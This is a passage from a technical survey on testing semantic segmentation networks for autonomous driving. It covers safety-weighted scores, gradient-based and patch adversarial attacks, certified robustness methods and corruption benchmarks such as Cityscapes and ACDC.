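Another approach keeps a single score but makes dangerous errors count more. Shaik (2024) proposes Safe mIoU in *IDD-AW*, which presents a dataset of driving scenes in bad weather. Safe mIoU arranges the classes in a tree and adds a penalty when a network mislabels an important class such as pedestrian or vehicle. The penalty grows with the distance in the tree between the correct class and the predicted one, so labelling a car as a truck is penalised less than labelling it as road. *ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic* (2024) describes a contest whose entrants had to optimise this score.

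The same networks score lower on Safe mIoU than on ordinary mIoU, and *IDD-AW* presents this drop as exposing safety problems. But the penalty in Safe mIoU can only lower a score, so the drop alone is weak evidence of such problems. Checking whether the penalty changes which network ranks first would be more informative.

Other scores weight pixels by position or relevance. *What Does Really Count* (Breitenstein, 2023) gives every pixel a weight based on visual and safety criteria, then applies the weights to the network's errors to find difficult, safety-relevant images in large datasets.

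Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns object detection. *EPSM* (2025) combines a lane score with an object score, which depends on how much avoiding danger depends on seeing the object and how severe a collision with it would be. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds the uncertainty about where pedestrians and other unprotected road users will move next. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) translates errors into physical quantities. For a falsely detected object, it calculates the speed the car would lose needlessly, in metres per second. For a missed object, it calculates the hardest braking needed to avoid it, in metres per second squared.

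These methods can't use a label map directly, because it doesn't separate individual objects or give their distances and speeds. A tester would have to add this information, as Brüggemann and colleagues did with distance. That may be one reason segmentation papers still rely on the older score. *RAHF-Net* (2026), which combines camera and lidar data, uses mIoU as its main measure "following common practice". It also reports IoU separately for pedestrians and traffic signs, to show whether small objects benefit too.

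### The assumptions behind the weights

The main objection to safety-weighted scores is that every weight contains an assumption about driving, which a single number conceals. For example, *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a fixed rectangle as the critical region in its experiments, placed at the bottom centre of the image, 70% as high and 60% as wide as the picture. On a Cityscapes frame, with the focal length assumed above, the rectangle reaches 2.7 metres to either side at a distance of 10 metres. A pedestrian 3 metres to the side at that distance is outside it, but could step in front of the car within seconds. At 50 metres, the rectangle reaches almost 14 metres to either side, which on many streets would include the front gardens.

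Class trees contain similar choices. Cityscapes groups road and sidewalk together as flat surfaces. If a tester based the penalty on this grouping, labelling sidewalk as road would count as a mild error, even though it could send the car towards pedestrians.

Which error is worse also depends on who uses the output. *Safety-oriented sidewalk and road segmentation for smartphone-based assistive navigation* (2026) is about guiding pedestrians, and its main safety measure is how often a network labels road as sidewalk. For a car, labeling sidewalk as road is usually more dangerous. The ranking of two networks could therefore change depending on whether they guide cars or pedestrians.

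Even when the direction is clear, the size of a weight may not be. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) gives more weight to the parts of an object closer to the car:

weight = (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

For an object centred 10 metres away, a point at 8 metres counts 1.5 times as much as one at 12 metres if α is 1, and 3.4 times as much if α is 3. The formula allows any α from zero upwards. One way to justify a particular value is to check it against driving results. The paper reports that another of its safety scores correlates strongly with how often the driving system collides.

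Leaving out the weights is also a choice, because it weights all errors equally. *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (2019) makes this argument about the step that turns a network's probabilities into labels. Suppose a pixel has a 10% probability of being a person and a 90% probability of being road. The usual rule picks the most probable class, road, which treats both possible errors as equally bad. If overlooking a person is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected cost is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for the label road and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the label person, so person is the better label. The paper compares "egoistic" and "altruistic" sets of costs and concludes that choosing a rule means weighing human lives against other considerations in the long run.

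If a score penalizes missed people heavily, a network can do well by labeling much of the street as person. It would miss almost nobody, but the car would keep braking for shadows. Reporting missed people and false alarms separately reveals this problem, as the two quantities in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* do. A tester who wants a single weighted score should also report the weights and how the networks rank under several other plausible weights. A network that leads under all of them is a much safer choice than one that leads only when α is 3.

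## Searching for the worst case

Even the lowest score in a corruption test reflects only the corruptions on its list and the random patterns the program happened to draw. To get closer to the real worst case, some researchers use a program to search for the disturbance that most lowers a given network's performance. Others try to prove that no disturbance below a certain size can change the output.

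### Why chosen noise does more damage than random noise

Suppose the score for "person" at one pixel depends on 10,000 colour values around it, and changing any of these values by one step moves the score by 0.001, up or down. If noise moves every value by 8 steps in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically changes by 8 × 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.8. If a program instead chooses each direction to lower the score, the score falls by 8 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 80, a hundred times as much.

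Real networks respond in this simple way only to very small changes, but the effect is also large in practice. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attacked PSPNet, a convolutional network. Ten rounds of an attack that could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 reduced its mIoU on Cityscapes from 74.0% to 1.0%. By comparison, the weakest Gaussian noise in the standard suite has a standard deviation of about 20 steps.

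Testing every possible disturbance is infeasible. A Cityscapes frame has 6.3 million colour values, and within a limit of 8 steps there are up to 17 options for each, so the program would have to test every combination of these options.

### Following the gradient

An attack needs a limit on how much it can change the image, because otherwise it could replace the whole street scene. The usual limit, ε, applies to the largest change in any single colour value, which is called the maximum norm of the disturbance. Researchers write a limit of 8 steps on the 0–255 colour scale as 8/255.

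Within this limit, the program tries to make the network's loss as large as possible. The loss measures how wrong the output is, averaged over all N pixels:

L = (1/N) · Σ −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the network assigns to a pixel's correct class. A pixel with p = 0.9 adds 0.1 to the sum, and one with p = 0.01 adds 4.6.

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), works in rounds:

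1. The program adds a little random noise to the original image, within the limit.
2. It runs the network on the result and computes the loss.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss. For every colour value, the sign of the gradient indicates whether a slightly higher value would increase or reduce the loss.
4. It moves every value by a fixed amount α in the direction that increases the loss.
5. It moves any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the limit, and returns to step 2.

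Steps 3 to 5 amount to this formula, in which X is the current image and X′ the next one:

X′ = clip(X + α · sign(∇L))

Gu and colleagues use an α of 0.01, or about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. If a colour value starts at 100 and the gradient always points upwards, the value rises to 102.6, 105.1 and 107.7, then stops at 108.

Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, so only testers with full access to the network can use this method. Finding an image within the limit that the network gets almost entirely wrong proves that the network can fail this badly. If the search finds no such image, the network may be robust, or the search may have been too weak.

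### Pixels that are already wrong

In segmentation, the average loss is a poor guide to the number of wrong pixels. Suppose the network mislabels a pixel, giving the correct class a probability of 0.1. Lowering this probability to 0.001 raises the pixel's loss by 4.6 but leaves the label map unchanged. At another pixel, the network splits its probability between two classes and gives the correct one 0.6. Lowering this to 0.4 raises the loss by only 0.4 but changes the label.

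PGD gains far more from the first pixel, so it wastes much of its effort on pixels that are already wrong. Gu and colleagues therefore weight the two groups differently in their own attack, SegPGD:

L = (1 − λ) · (loss of correct pixels) + λ · (loss of wrong pixels)

λ = (t − 1) / (2T)

Here t is the current round and T the total number of rounds. With 20 rounds, λ is 0 in round 1, so only correct pixels count. In round 11 it is 0.25, and correct pixels count three times as much as wrong ones. In round 20 it is 0.475, and the two groups count almost equally. Ignoring the wrong pixels in every round works less well, because some of them become correct again while the program is working on the others.

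Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replace the division into right and wrong with a gradual weight. It is the cosine similarity between the network's probabilities and a perfect output, which would give the correct class 1 and all others 0:

weight = p / √(sum of the squared probabilities of all classes)

If a model assigns a pixel at the kerb probabilities of 0.60 for sidewalk, 0.35 for road and 0.05 for a third class, CosPGD's weight is 0.86 when sidewalk is correct, 0.50 when road is correct and 0.07 when the third class is correct. The weight changes very little when the predicted class changes. If the correct class's probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49 against a single rival, the weight falls from 0.72 to 0.69, whereas SegPGD switches the pixel from the correctly classified group to the misclassified one. Agnihotri and colleagues report that CosPGD outperforms SegPGD by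 a clear margin. CosPGD also works for tasks without right and wrong labels, such as estimating how far each pixel has moved between two frames.

### Attacks that are too weak or too strong to compare networks

The number of attack rounds can affect which network looks more robust. Gu and colleagues tested this on versions of PSPNet that had undergone adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data. The table shows each version's mIoU on Cityscapes under PGD with ε = 8/255. The first column gives the attack used in training and its number of rounds.

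| Attack in training | Clean | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 40 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD, 3 rounds | 71.3% | 28.8% | 17.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| SegPGD, 3 rounds | 71.0% | 33.5% | 25.2% | 19.2% | 13.0% |
| PGD, 7 rounds | 69.9% | 26.0% | 24.8% | 23.9% | 22.8% |
| SegPGD, 7 rounds | 70.2% | 27.1% | 25.6% | 24.3% | 23.1% |

The two networks trained with three rounds lead after 10 attack rounds but are far behind the other two after 100. These networks are from 2022, but the problem applies to any network trained to resist attacks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* stops at 20 rounds on the grounds that this is enough to compare networks. In the table, SegPGD with three training rounds is still half a point ahead of PGD with seven after 20 attack rounds, but almost ten points behind after 100.

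The attack tends to be too strong for networks without such training. At ε = 8/255, nearly all the networks in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* fail completely, so ReM cannot rank them.

One solution is to limit the disturbance by its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The program can then change a few values a lot or many values a little. Under the benchmark's Euclidean limits, the networks keep enough of their performance for their robustness to be compared. Those with a higher clean mIoU generally do better, and large versions of SegFormer are somewhat robust. The main results come from ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, though the benchmark reports that performance correlates strongly across its datasets.

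A test can also measure how large a disturbance must be to cause a given loss, rather than how bad the output can get within a given limit. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction. If one network collapses at a limit of 1 step and another at 6 steps, both score close to zero at 8 steps. Reporting the smallest limit that halves each network's mIoU would show the difference between them.

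### Damage in one part of the image

Mud, glare and raindrops often affect only part of an image. In *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2026) examined how such localized corruptions affect the labels predicted for the rest of the image. They tested 14 networks on the 500 Cityscapes validation images, which they shrank to save computing time.

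For natural corruptions, their program divides the image into squares of 256 by 256 pixels and selects each square with a probability of 50%. It then applies a corruption function from the standard suite to the selected squares only:

x′ = c(x) · M + x · (1 − M)

M is a mask that is 1 inside the selected squares and 0 outside them, and c is the corruption. The program scores the two areas separately:

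accuracy inside = correct pixels inside the squares / all pixels inside

accuracy outside = correct pixels outside the squares / all pixels outside

Accuracy inside the damaged areas shows how well a network fills them in from their surroundings. If accuracy outside these areas falls, the damage has also affected predictions for unchanged pixels.

The table gives results at severity 3 for nine of the networks, averaged over five runs with different random squares. Each cell gives the accuracy inside the squares, then outside them. The formulas are based on pixel counts, but the paper labels the clean scores "MAcc", which usually means an average over classes. The values are therefore better for comparing networks than for reading on their own.

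| Network | Clean | Brightness | Snow | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9% | 70.2 / 79.1% | 27.9 / 75.4% | 60.2 / 79.1% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 79.3% | 67.6 / 76.4% | 26.5 / 70.9% | 54.0 / 74.8% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet | 80.6% | 71.7 / 75.7% | 29.2 / 68.4% | 40.3 / 67.6% |
| DeepLabV3, MobileNet | 76.7% | 66.6 / 72.3% | 32.1 / 63.9% | 36.3 / 64.4% |
| BiSeNet, ResNet-101 | 82.3% | 63.7 / 77.3% | 20.8 / 68.2% | 35.8 / 74.3% |
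| PIDNet-L | 82.1% | 60.9 / 76.7% | 24.9 / 69.3% | 36.4 / 71.7% |
| PSPNet | 81.6% | 60.5 / 74.5% | 14.6 / 63.6% | 35.3 / 70.9% |
| DDRNet-23 | 83.2% | 64.7 / 76.4% | 22.5 / 67.4% | 27.3 / 67.9% |
| ICNet | 72.7% | 50.3 / 64.0% | 22.7 / 48.1% | 37.5 / 58.1% |

The two SegFormers are transformers, and the rest are mainly convolutional. SegFormer-B1 has the highest accuracy outside the squares under all three corruptions. With noise at severity 5, it loses only 3 points in the untouched half of the image, while the small version of PIDNet drops from 80.0% to 52.8%. A car using this PIDNet could fail to recognize the road on the left because of noise on the right.

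Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues suggest that attention lets a transformer use information from the undamaged areas. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the attention. They also conclude that transformers are more robust to natural damage, which the results inside the squares only partly support. SegFormer has a large lead under noise, but DeepLabV3 with a MobileNet backbone is the best network in snow at every severity shown, and the ResNet version is slightly ahead under brightness at severity 3. Both transformers are small versions of one design, so other transformers might behave differently.

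The results also depend on how much of the image is damaged. With only a few snowy squares, the two DeepLabV3 networks did about as well as SegFormer, but their errors grew faster than SegFormer's as the damaged area increased. With noise, SegFormer did better even when the damaged area was small.

### Repeating the attack on pixels that are still correct

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues then replaced the natural corruptions with an attack on one square of 100 by 100 or 200 by 200 pixels in the centre of the image. They measured accuracy only outside the square, because almost any network fails inside it.

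A single attack missed many vulnerable pixels. Separate attacks on the classes road, sky and car had very different effects. An attack on all classes at once gave much the same result as the attack on road alone, probably because road fills so much of the picture.

Their method therefore attacks the same square several times. After each attack, the program records which pixels are wrong, and the next attack counts only the loss on pixels that every earlier attack left correct. At the end, a pixel counts as wrong if at least one attack made its label wrong.

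Suppose the network initially labels 100 pixels correctly. The first attack makes 50 of them wrong, the second another 20 and the third another 10. The cumulative accuracy is 20%, but it combines results from three different images. The second disturbance may have left many of the first 50 pixels correct, so there may be no single image on which the network does this badly. The method can show that each of those 80 pixels is vulnerable to some disturbance, which helps determine whether the network could miss a pedestrian at a certain spot. However, it overstates how bad the label map for a single frame could be.

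Under these attacks, the transformers did worse than most convolutional networks. With three attacks of 50 rounds each on the smaller square, a SegFormer's accuracy outside the square dropped from 73% to 25% at ε = 16/255 and to 17% at ε = 32/255. In a full-size Cityscapes frame, a square of that size would cover 0.5% of the pixels. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone was much more robust. PSPNet, which is convolutional but also combines information from the whole image, lost a lot of accuracy when the square measured 200 by 200 pixels.

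With the larger square and ε = 16/255, one attack removed about 60% of SegFormer's original accuracy and five attacks removed about 95%, so the result does not depend entirely on combining images. Moving the square to the bottom left corner hardly helped SegFormer, since attention connects all parts of the image.

The two tests thus favour different networks, and a tester who ran only one of them could pick a network with a serious weakness in the other. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both types by averaging the probabilities of a convolutional network, f₁, and a SegFormer, f₂:

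g = γ · f₁ + (1 − γ) · f₂

The attack targeted the combined network directly, so it could adapt to that network. At γ = 0.4, the combined network kept most of the convolutional network's resistance to attacks and made clearly fewer errors under natural noise. Its accuracy on clean images did not fall and in some cases improved. The best results came from pairs that included DeepLabV3.

It is unclear how much weight each network had at this setting. A higher γ gives more weight to the convolutional network in the formula, but to SegFormer in the paper's description of the results. The only natural corruption in this experiment was Gaussian noise, under which SegFormer has its largest lead. In snow, where SegFormer has no such lead inside the squares, the combination might gain much less. The car would also have to run two networks for every frame.

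### Printed patches

All of these attacks require changing the pixels after the camera has recorded them. A more realistic attacker would put up a poster with an adversarial pattern next to the road. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) compared the effect of such patterns in digital images, in a simulator and on a real street. These patterns are visible to everyone, so they can change each colour value by any amount.

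They first placed patches of 300 by 600 pixels, about 9% of the frame, in Cityscapes images. The table gives the mIoU for a random pattern and for two computed patterns, one of which had to work at varying positions and sizes.

| Network | No patch | Random pattern | Computed for varying positions | Computed for one fixed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78% | 60% | 38% | 28% |
| BiSeNet | 69% | 54% | 19% | 5% |
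| DDRNet | 78% | 65% | 45% | 9% |
| PSPNet | 79% | 67% | 1% | 0% |

Even a random pattern lowers the score by 12 to 18 points, partly because the pattern hides what is behind it. The computed patterns lower it far more, and those computed for a fixed position lower it the most.

In the CARLA simulator, the researchers put the patterns on three billboards, each 3.75 by 7.5 metres. The fixed-position patterns, which were the most damaging in the digital test, now had almost no effect, lowering mIoU by at most 2 points compared with a random pattern. Patterns designed for the particular billboard lowered it by 2 to 13 points.

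Nesti and colleagues printed a 1 by 2 metre poster and filmed it from a car. ICNet mislabelled a sizeable area around the poster, but the rest of the street was unaffected, and the effect weakened with distance. They had to limit these tests because of traffic, changing weather and printing costs, and they describe the results as preliminary. They conclude that the practical relevance of such attacks is doubtful.

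Part of the difference is probably due to size. With the focal length assumed earlier for the Cityscapes camera, a poster 2 metres wide would have to be about 7.5 metres away to fill 600 pixels. A moving car is that close only briefly. Changing angles, light and print quality also alter the pattern.

These results are old, and all four networks are mainly convolutional. Later work found that a small square can disrupt SegFormer's output across the image, so a transformer might react more strongly to a poster. Neither study tested a printed patch on a transformer.

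### Certificates from noisy copies

An attack can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as what it found. A certificate limits how bad the worst case can be by proving that a pixel's label stays the same under every disturbance up to a certain size, called the certificate's radius.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, introduced a method called SegCertify, which works with any segmentation network:

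1. It makes many copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and runs the network on all of them.
2. For every pixel, it finds the most common class.
3. It tests whether the probability of this class is above a threshold τ.
4. If so, the pixel keeps the class. If not, the method abstains and leaves the pixel without a label.

The radius, measured by the Euclidean norm with colour values from 0 to 1, is

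R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.75) is about 0.67. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.17.

The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of the original image and those of the attacked image. A small change to the image shifts every noisy copy by the same amount, so the two sets still mostly overlap. If the network chooses a class in a share p of the original copies, it chooses that class in a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) after a shift of length d. If p is above τ and d is at most R, this share is more than one half, so the class keeps its majority.

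The method cannot try all possible noise, so it estimates the probabilities, and some estimates will be wrong. If every pixel had a 0.1% risk of a false certificate, an image with a million pixels could contain a thousand of them. SegCertify applies a stricter test to each pixel to keep the risk of any false certificate in the image below a chosen value, α. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) states that when the method assigns a class rather than abstaining, that class is certified with confidence 1 − α.

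Fischer and colleagues achieved a certified pixel accuracy of up to 88% on Cityscapes, with an mIoU of about 60%. The method abstains mainly at the boundaries between classes. In driving scenes, these include kerbs and the outlines of people, where a planner most needs a label.

The guarantee applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies of the image, not to the network's ordinary output, so a car would have to run its network dozens of times per frame to benefit. The network must also handle the noise, which at σ = 0.25 is almost as strong as severity 4 Gaussian noise in the standard suite.

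### A network with a built-in limit

Massena and colleagues avoid the repeated runs by constructing every layer of a DeepLabV3-like network to limit how much a change in the image can change the output. If two images are a distance d apart, their outputs are at most L · d apart, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant.

For a pixel with the correct label, the radius then follows from a single run:

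R = (highest class score − second-highest class score) / (√2 · L)

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the radius is 0.14. To flip several pixels, an attacker has to share the permitted change ε among them. The program sorts the pixels by radius and finds the largest number n for which

R₁² + R₂² + … + Rₙ² ≤ ε²

At most n pixels can then be wrong. For example, if the weakest pixels all have a radius of 0.06 and ε is 0.1, the squared radii of two pixels add up to 0.0072, which is within ε² = 0.01, but a third would bring the sum to 0.0108. Pixels that are wrong even without a perturbation have a radius of 0, so they are counted first. Unlike SegCertify's guarantee, this one holds with certainty.

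The table compares the methods on Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The last column gives the share of pixels certified as correct, and abstentions count as errors. SegCertify's permitted risk of a false certificate is 0.1% per image.

| Radius | Method | Network runs | Time per image | Certified correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Built-in limit | 1 | about 0.1 s | 81.8% |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 60 | 59.8 s | 53.5% |
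| 0.10 | SegCertify | 80 | 62.1 s | 83.1% |
| 0.17 | Built-in limit | 1 | about 0.1 s | 77.3% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 60.3 s | 38.9% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 63.3 s | 84.8% |

The built-in limit is about 600 times faster, but SegCertify certifies more pixels with enough runs. Doubling the runs from 60 to 120 adds only 3 seconds, so the statistical tests for a million pixels probably take most of its runtime. The comparison is imperfect because SegCertify ran on only 100 images and used a different network.

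SegCertify scored low with 60 runs because Massena and colleagues had to use stronger noise (σ = 0.4), which makes the images harder to label. At σ = 0.2, a radius of 0.17 requires a τ of 0.80. To keep the combined risk below 0.1% across a million pixels at that τ, even a pixel with the same class in every run needs about 95 runs. Stronger noise lowers τ, so 60 runs can be enough.

The faster method also does not work for ordinary transformers, because standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant. Its bound is pessimistic because it assumes that an attacker can produce any output change of the permitted size. When Massena and colleagues attacked their networks on photographs of pets, accuracy under attack stayed above the certified accuracy by a margin that grew with ε, and the true worst-case accuracy lies between the two.

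A certified accuracy of 81.8% can still leave out the objects that matter most. The pedestrian at 50 metres who fills 1,200 pixels makes up about 0.06% of a Cityscapes frame, so the remaining 18.2% could include every distant person. Certificates for a single class are possible, but they can be much weaker. Using images from inside the bowel, Massena and colleagues certified a limit on how many of a polyp's pixels a network could miss. At a radius of 0.1, they could guarantee only that the miss rate would not exceed 61%.

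### Why a norm bound does not cover fog or rain

The certified radii are much smaller than ordinary disturbances. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 3.1 million colour values, and a radius of 0.17 allows an attacker to change about 1,900 of them by one step each on the 0 to 255 scale. Turning one white pixel black is a change of length √3, or about 1.7, which is ten times the radius. The weakest brightness corruption in the standard suite adds 0.1 to every value, a change of length about 177, which is roughly a thousand times the radius.

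Fog is also far outside the limit of the usual attacks. In the earlier example, fog with β = 0.02 per metre changes the dark coat of a pedestrian at 50 metres from 0.20 to 0.58. That is 97 steps, while ε = 8/255 permits only 8. A network could therefore pass every attack at 8/255 and still fail in this fog.

Raising ε to 97 steps would not solve this. In clear air, the coat and the wall behind it differ by only 76 steps, so the attacker could paint the coat exactly the wall's colour. The pedestrian would be invisible, and no network could be expected to find them. A norm limits how much each pixel changes but doesn't distinguish fog, which changes pixels in a regular way, from a disturbance that removes a person.

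To test for weather, a tester can instead search through the settings of a weather model. The distance-based fog formula has two settings, the density β and the brightness of the fog. The program could try 20 values of each, which makes 400 images per street scene, and report the combination with the lowest mIoU. A proof may also be possible for some changes, since Fischer and colleagues note that their method can be combined with smoothing methods for changes with a few settings, such as rotations. But a search or proof would only cover fog that follows the formula.

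## Which models fail, on what, and with what confidence

Results from corruption tests are fairly consistent on which disturbances do the most damage, but less consistent on why, and on what makes one network more robust than another. The benchmark by Kamann and Rother is still among the most detailed on both points, although the networks it tested are now outdated.

### What hurt the networks of 2019

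Kamann and Rother compared 12 networks. They also changed single components of DeepLabv3+, retrained it on clean images and tested it again on corrupted ones. They did this with several backbones on three datasets (Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and ADE20K), which took over 100 training runs.

The table compares the 12 networks on Cityscapes, where they average 74.9% mIoU on clean images. The averages are calculated from the published values, and the noise rows cover only the three weakest noise levels.

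| Corruption | Average mIoU | Lowest network | Highest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic lens blur | 72.5% | 61.1% | 80.3% |
| Brightness | 59.2% | 41.0% | 75.9% |
| Motion blur | 55.6% | 42.7% | 64.1% |
| Lens distortion | 55.2% | 35.7% | 73.0% |
| Defocus blur | 50.5% | 31.1% | 60.9% |
| Fog | 49.9% | 27.3% | 67.9% |
| Spatter | 42.2% | 30.5% | 50.7% |
| Realistic noise | 35.4% | 18.8% | 50.2% |
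| JPEG compression | 27.9% | 12.0% | 40.2% |
| Frost | 20.7% | 11.0% | 32.6% |
| Snow | 13.2% | 6.3% | 19.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 11.2% | 5.5% | 17.0% |

The realistic lens blur is by far the mildest corruption, and only two of the oldest networks lose more than 5 points from it. Noise, snow, frost and JPEG compression do much more damage, and no network reaches 20% in snow.

Lens distortion lowers the scores of the six DeepLabv3+ versions by 5 to 8 points and those of the six other networks by 30 to 38. GSCNN, the best network on clean images, loses the most.

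### Lost texture or added texture

Kamann and Rother noticed that the most damaging corruptions spoil texture, the fine pattern of a surface such as the grain of asphalt. They cite Geirhos and colleagues, who found that networks trained to recognise objects in photographs rely more on texture than on shape, unlike people. Noise that leaves every outline visible could therefore confuse a network much more than a person.

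Blur doesn't fit this explanation well. Defocus blur removes almost all the grain of the asphalt, yet the networks still keep about half of their possible score over the five levels. The explanation works better if the harm comes from false texture that a corruption adds. Noise adds specks, snow adds flakes, frost adds crystals and JPEG compression adds block edges, while blur and brightness add no fine pattern.

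The strength of the corruptions could also explain part of the ranking. The networks score 24 points higher on the realistic noise than on the stronger Gaussian noise, but realistic noise and defocus blur differ by only 15 points. If the Gaussian noise had been as mild as the realistic noise, noise would stand out much less.

GSCNN's results only partly fit the theory. It has a separate branch for object outlines, so it should depend less on texture than the others. It is the best of the 12 networks in frost, but the worst under JPEG compression, Gaussian noise and impulse noise. Noise creates false edges all over the image, which may mislead the outline branch. Kamann and Rother also speculate, without testing it, that Xception backbones may rely more on shape than other backbones do.

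### A better clean score and a worse network

DeepLabv3+ has a module between the backbone and the decoder that combines information at several scales. The standard module, ASPP, uses atrous convolutions, which are filters with gaps between the points they sample. A 3-by-3 filter with a spacing of 6 covers an area 13 positions wide but samples only nine values.

Kamann and Rother replaced ASPP with the Dense Prediction Cell, a module that an automated search had selected for the best performance on clean images. The table shows the effect of this change and four others on Cityscapes, with the Xception-71 backbone.

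| Change to DeepLabv3+ | Clean mIoU | Average, 5 types of noise | Average, 14 other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 27.3% | 53.7% |
| Dense Prediction Cell instead of ASPP | 78.8% | 19.2% | 52.2% |
| ASPP removed | 73.9% | 28.0% | 51.5% |
| No atrous convolutions in the backbone | 77.9% | 20.1% | 52.7% |
| No direct link from early layers to the decoder | 77.9% | 26.5% | 53.1% |
| Global average pooling added | 78.6% | 22.9% | 54.4% |

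The Dense Prediction Cell raises the score by 0.2 points on clean images but lowers it by 8 under noise. A developer who looked only at the clean score would choose it. Removing ASPP, by contrast, lowers the score by almost 5 points on clean images but does not lower it under noise.

Kamann and Rother conclude that the search overfitted to clean images. One result on PASCAL VOC supports this, because the module did the most harm there with Xception-71, the backbone used in the search. Another possible reason they give is that the module learns fewer multi-scale features than ASPP. One module is not enough evidence to tell whether automated search is generally bad for robustness. If it is, they suggest running the search on corrupted images.

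A plausible reason that atrous convolutions help against blur is that neighbouring pixels in a blurred image are nearly identical, so a filter that skips some of them collects more information. This benefit did not appear on PASCAL VOC. Kamann and Rother think this is because its photographs contain few small, distant objects, which networks without atrous convolutions often overlook. Global average pooling, which adds a summary of the whole image, improved every backbone on PASCAL VOC but made Xception-71 more sensitive to noise on Cityscapes. On ADE20K, none of the architectural changes mattered much, so a design rule drawn from one dataset needs checking on another.

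### Has robustness kept up with accuracy?

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* covers a later generation of networks. Its segmentation part tests 76 trained models on four datasets, including Cityscapes and ACDC, in 2,052 evaluations. It uses the 15 standard corruptions at severity level 3. Although the benchmark dates from 2025, the network designs it tests range from UNet (2015) to InternImage (April 2023).

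Its main finding is that accuracy on clean images has risen faster than robustness. The evidence comes mostly from ADE20K, a dataset of photographs of everyday scenes. InternImage scores highest on the corrupted versions of these images, but still well below its score on the clean ones. Larger models tend to do somewhat better, though size matters less than design.

The results on Cityscapes are less clear-cut. Larger networks do slightly better under most corruptions, with a small DeepLabv3+ as the main exception. Networks' scores on clean images from ADE20K and Cityscapes correlate closely, but their scores under the worst corruption correlate only weakly. Robustness on ADE20K's photographs of rooms and landscapes is a poor predictor of robustness on street scenes.

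Whether robustness improves as much as clean accuracy also depends on which networks are compared. In Kamann and Rother's results, PSPNet's mIoU is 10.2 points higher than DilatedNet's on clean images but only 4.6 points higher on average over the 19 corruptions. Within DeepLabv3+, replacing the MobileNet-V2 backbone with Xception-71 adds 6.6 points on clean images and 11.4 under corruption.

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) reported a more favourable result on real shifts. It tested Cityscapes-trained networks on IDD, which shows Indian streets, and on ACDC. It compared older designs with ResNet backbones to three transformers (SETR, Segmenter and SegFormer) and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional backbone. From Cityscapes to ACDC, the error (100% minus mIoU) roughly tripled for the older networks and doubled for the newer ones.

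SETR and Segmenter were hardly better than the older networks on Cityscapes itself, but they were among the best on ACDC. Clean scores did not show this advantage or the weakness of the Dense Prediction Cell.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because testing a model on the worst of 15 artificial corruptions is different from testing it in real bad weather. However, Agnihotri and colleagues report that performance on the two tests correlates.

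### Transformers, or simply newer networks

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports that transformer backbones do significantly better than convolutional ones on corrupted images. The biggest SegFormer's large lead over DeepLabv3+ under Gaussian noise seems to confirm this.

The benchmark counts InternImage as a transformer, although it is built from deformable convolutions, which are filters that adjust their sampling points to the image. The benchmark also singles out InternImage for its performance under corruption, so a convolutional design contributes to the transformer group's lead. Results for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, also cast doubt on whether transformer designs explain that lead. De Jorge and colleagues found ConvNeXt clearly more robust than the older convolutional networks, and no single family of newer networks did best on every dataset. In the benchmark's tests of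 object detectors, one version of ConvNeXt did about as well under corruption as the transformers.

These comparisons also don't separate the effect of a network's design from the effect of its training. De Jorge and colleagues used each network's original training recipe to compare all of them at their best, so a newer network may owe its lead to better training. The evidence that newer networks are more robust is therefore stronger than the evidence that attention is the reason.

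### What large pretrained backbones changed

Segmentation networks for driving scenes usually start from a backbone pretrained on other images, which for years came mostly from ImageNet. Vision foundation models instead train on much larger and more varied collections, often without human labels. Several driving-scene tests have included DINOv2, a transformer of this kind.

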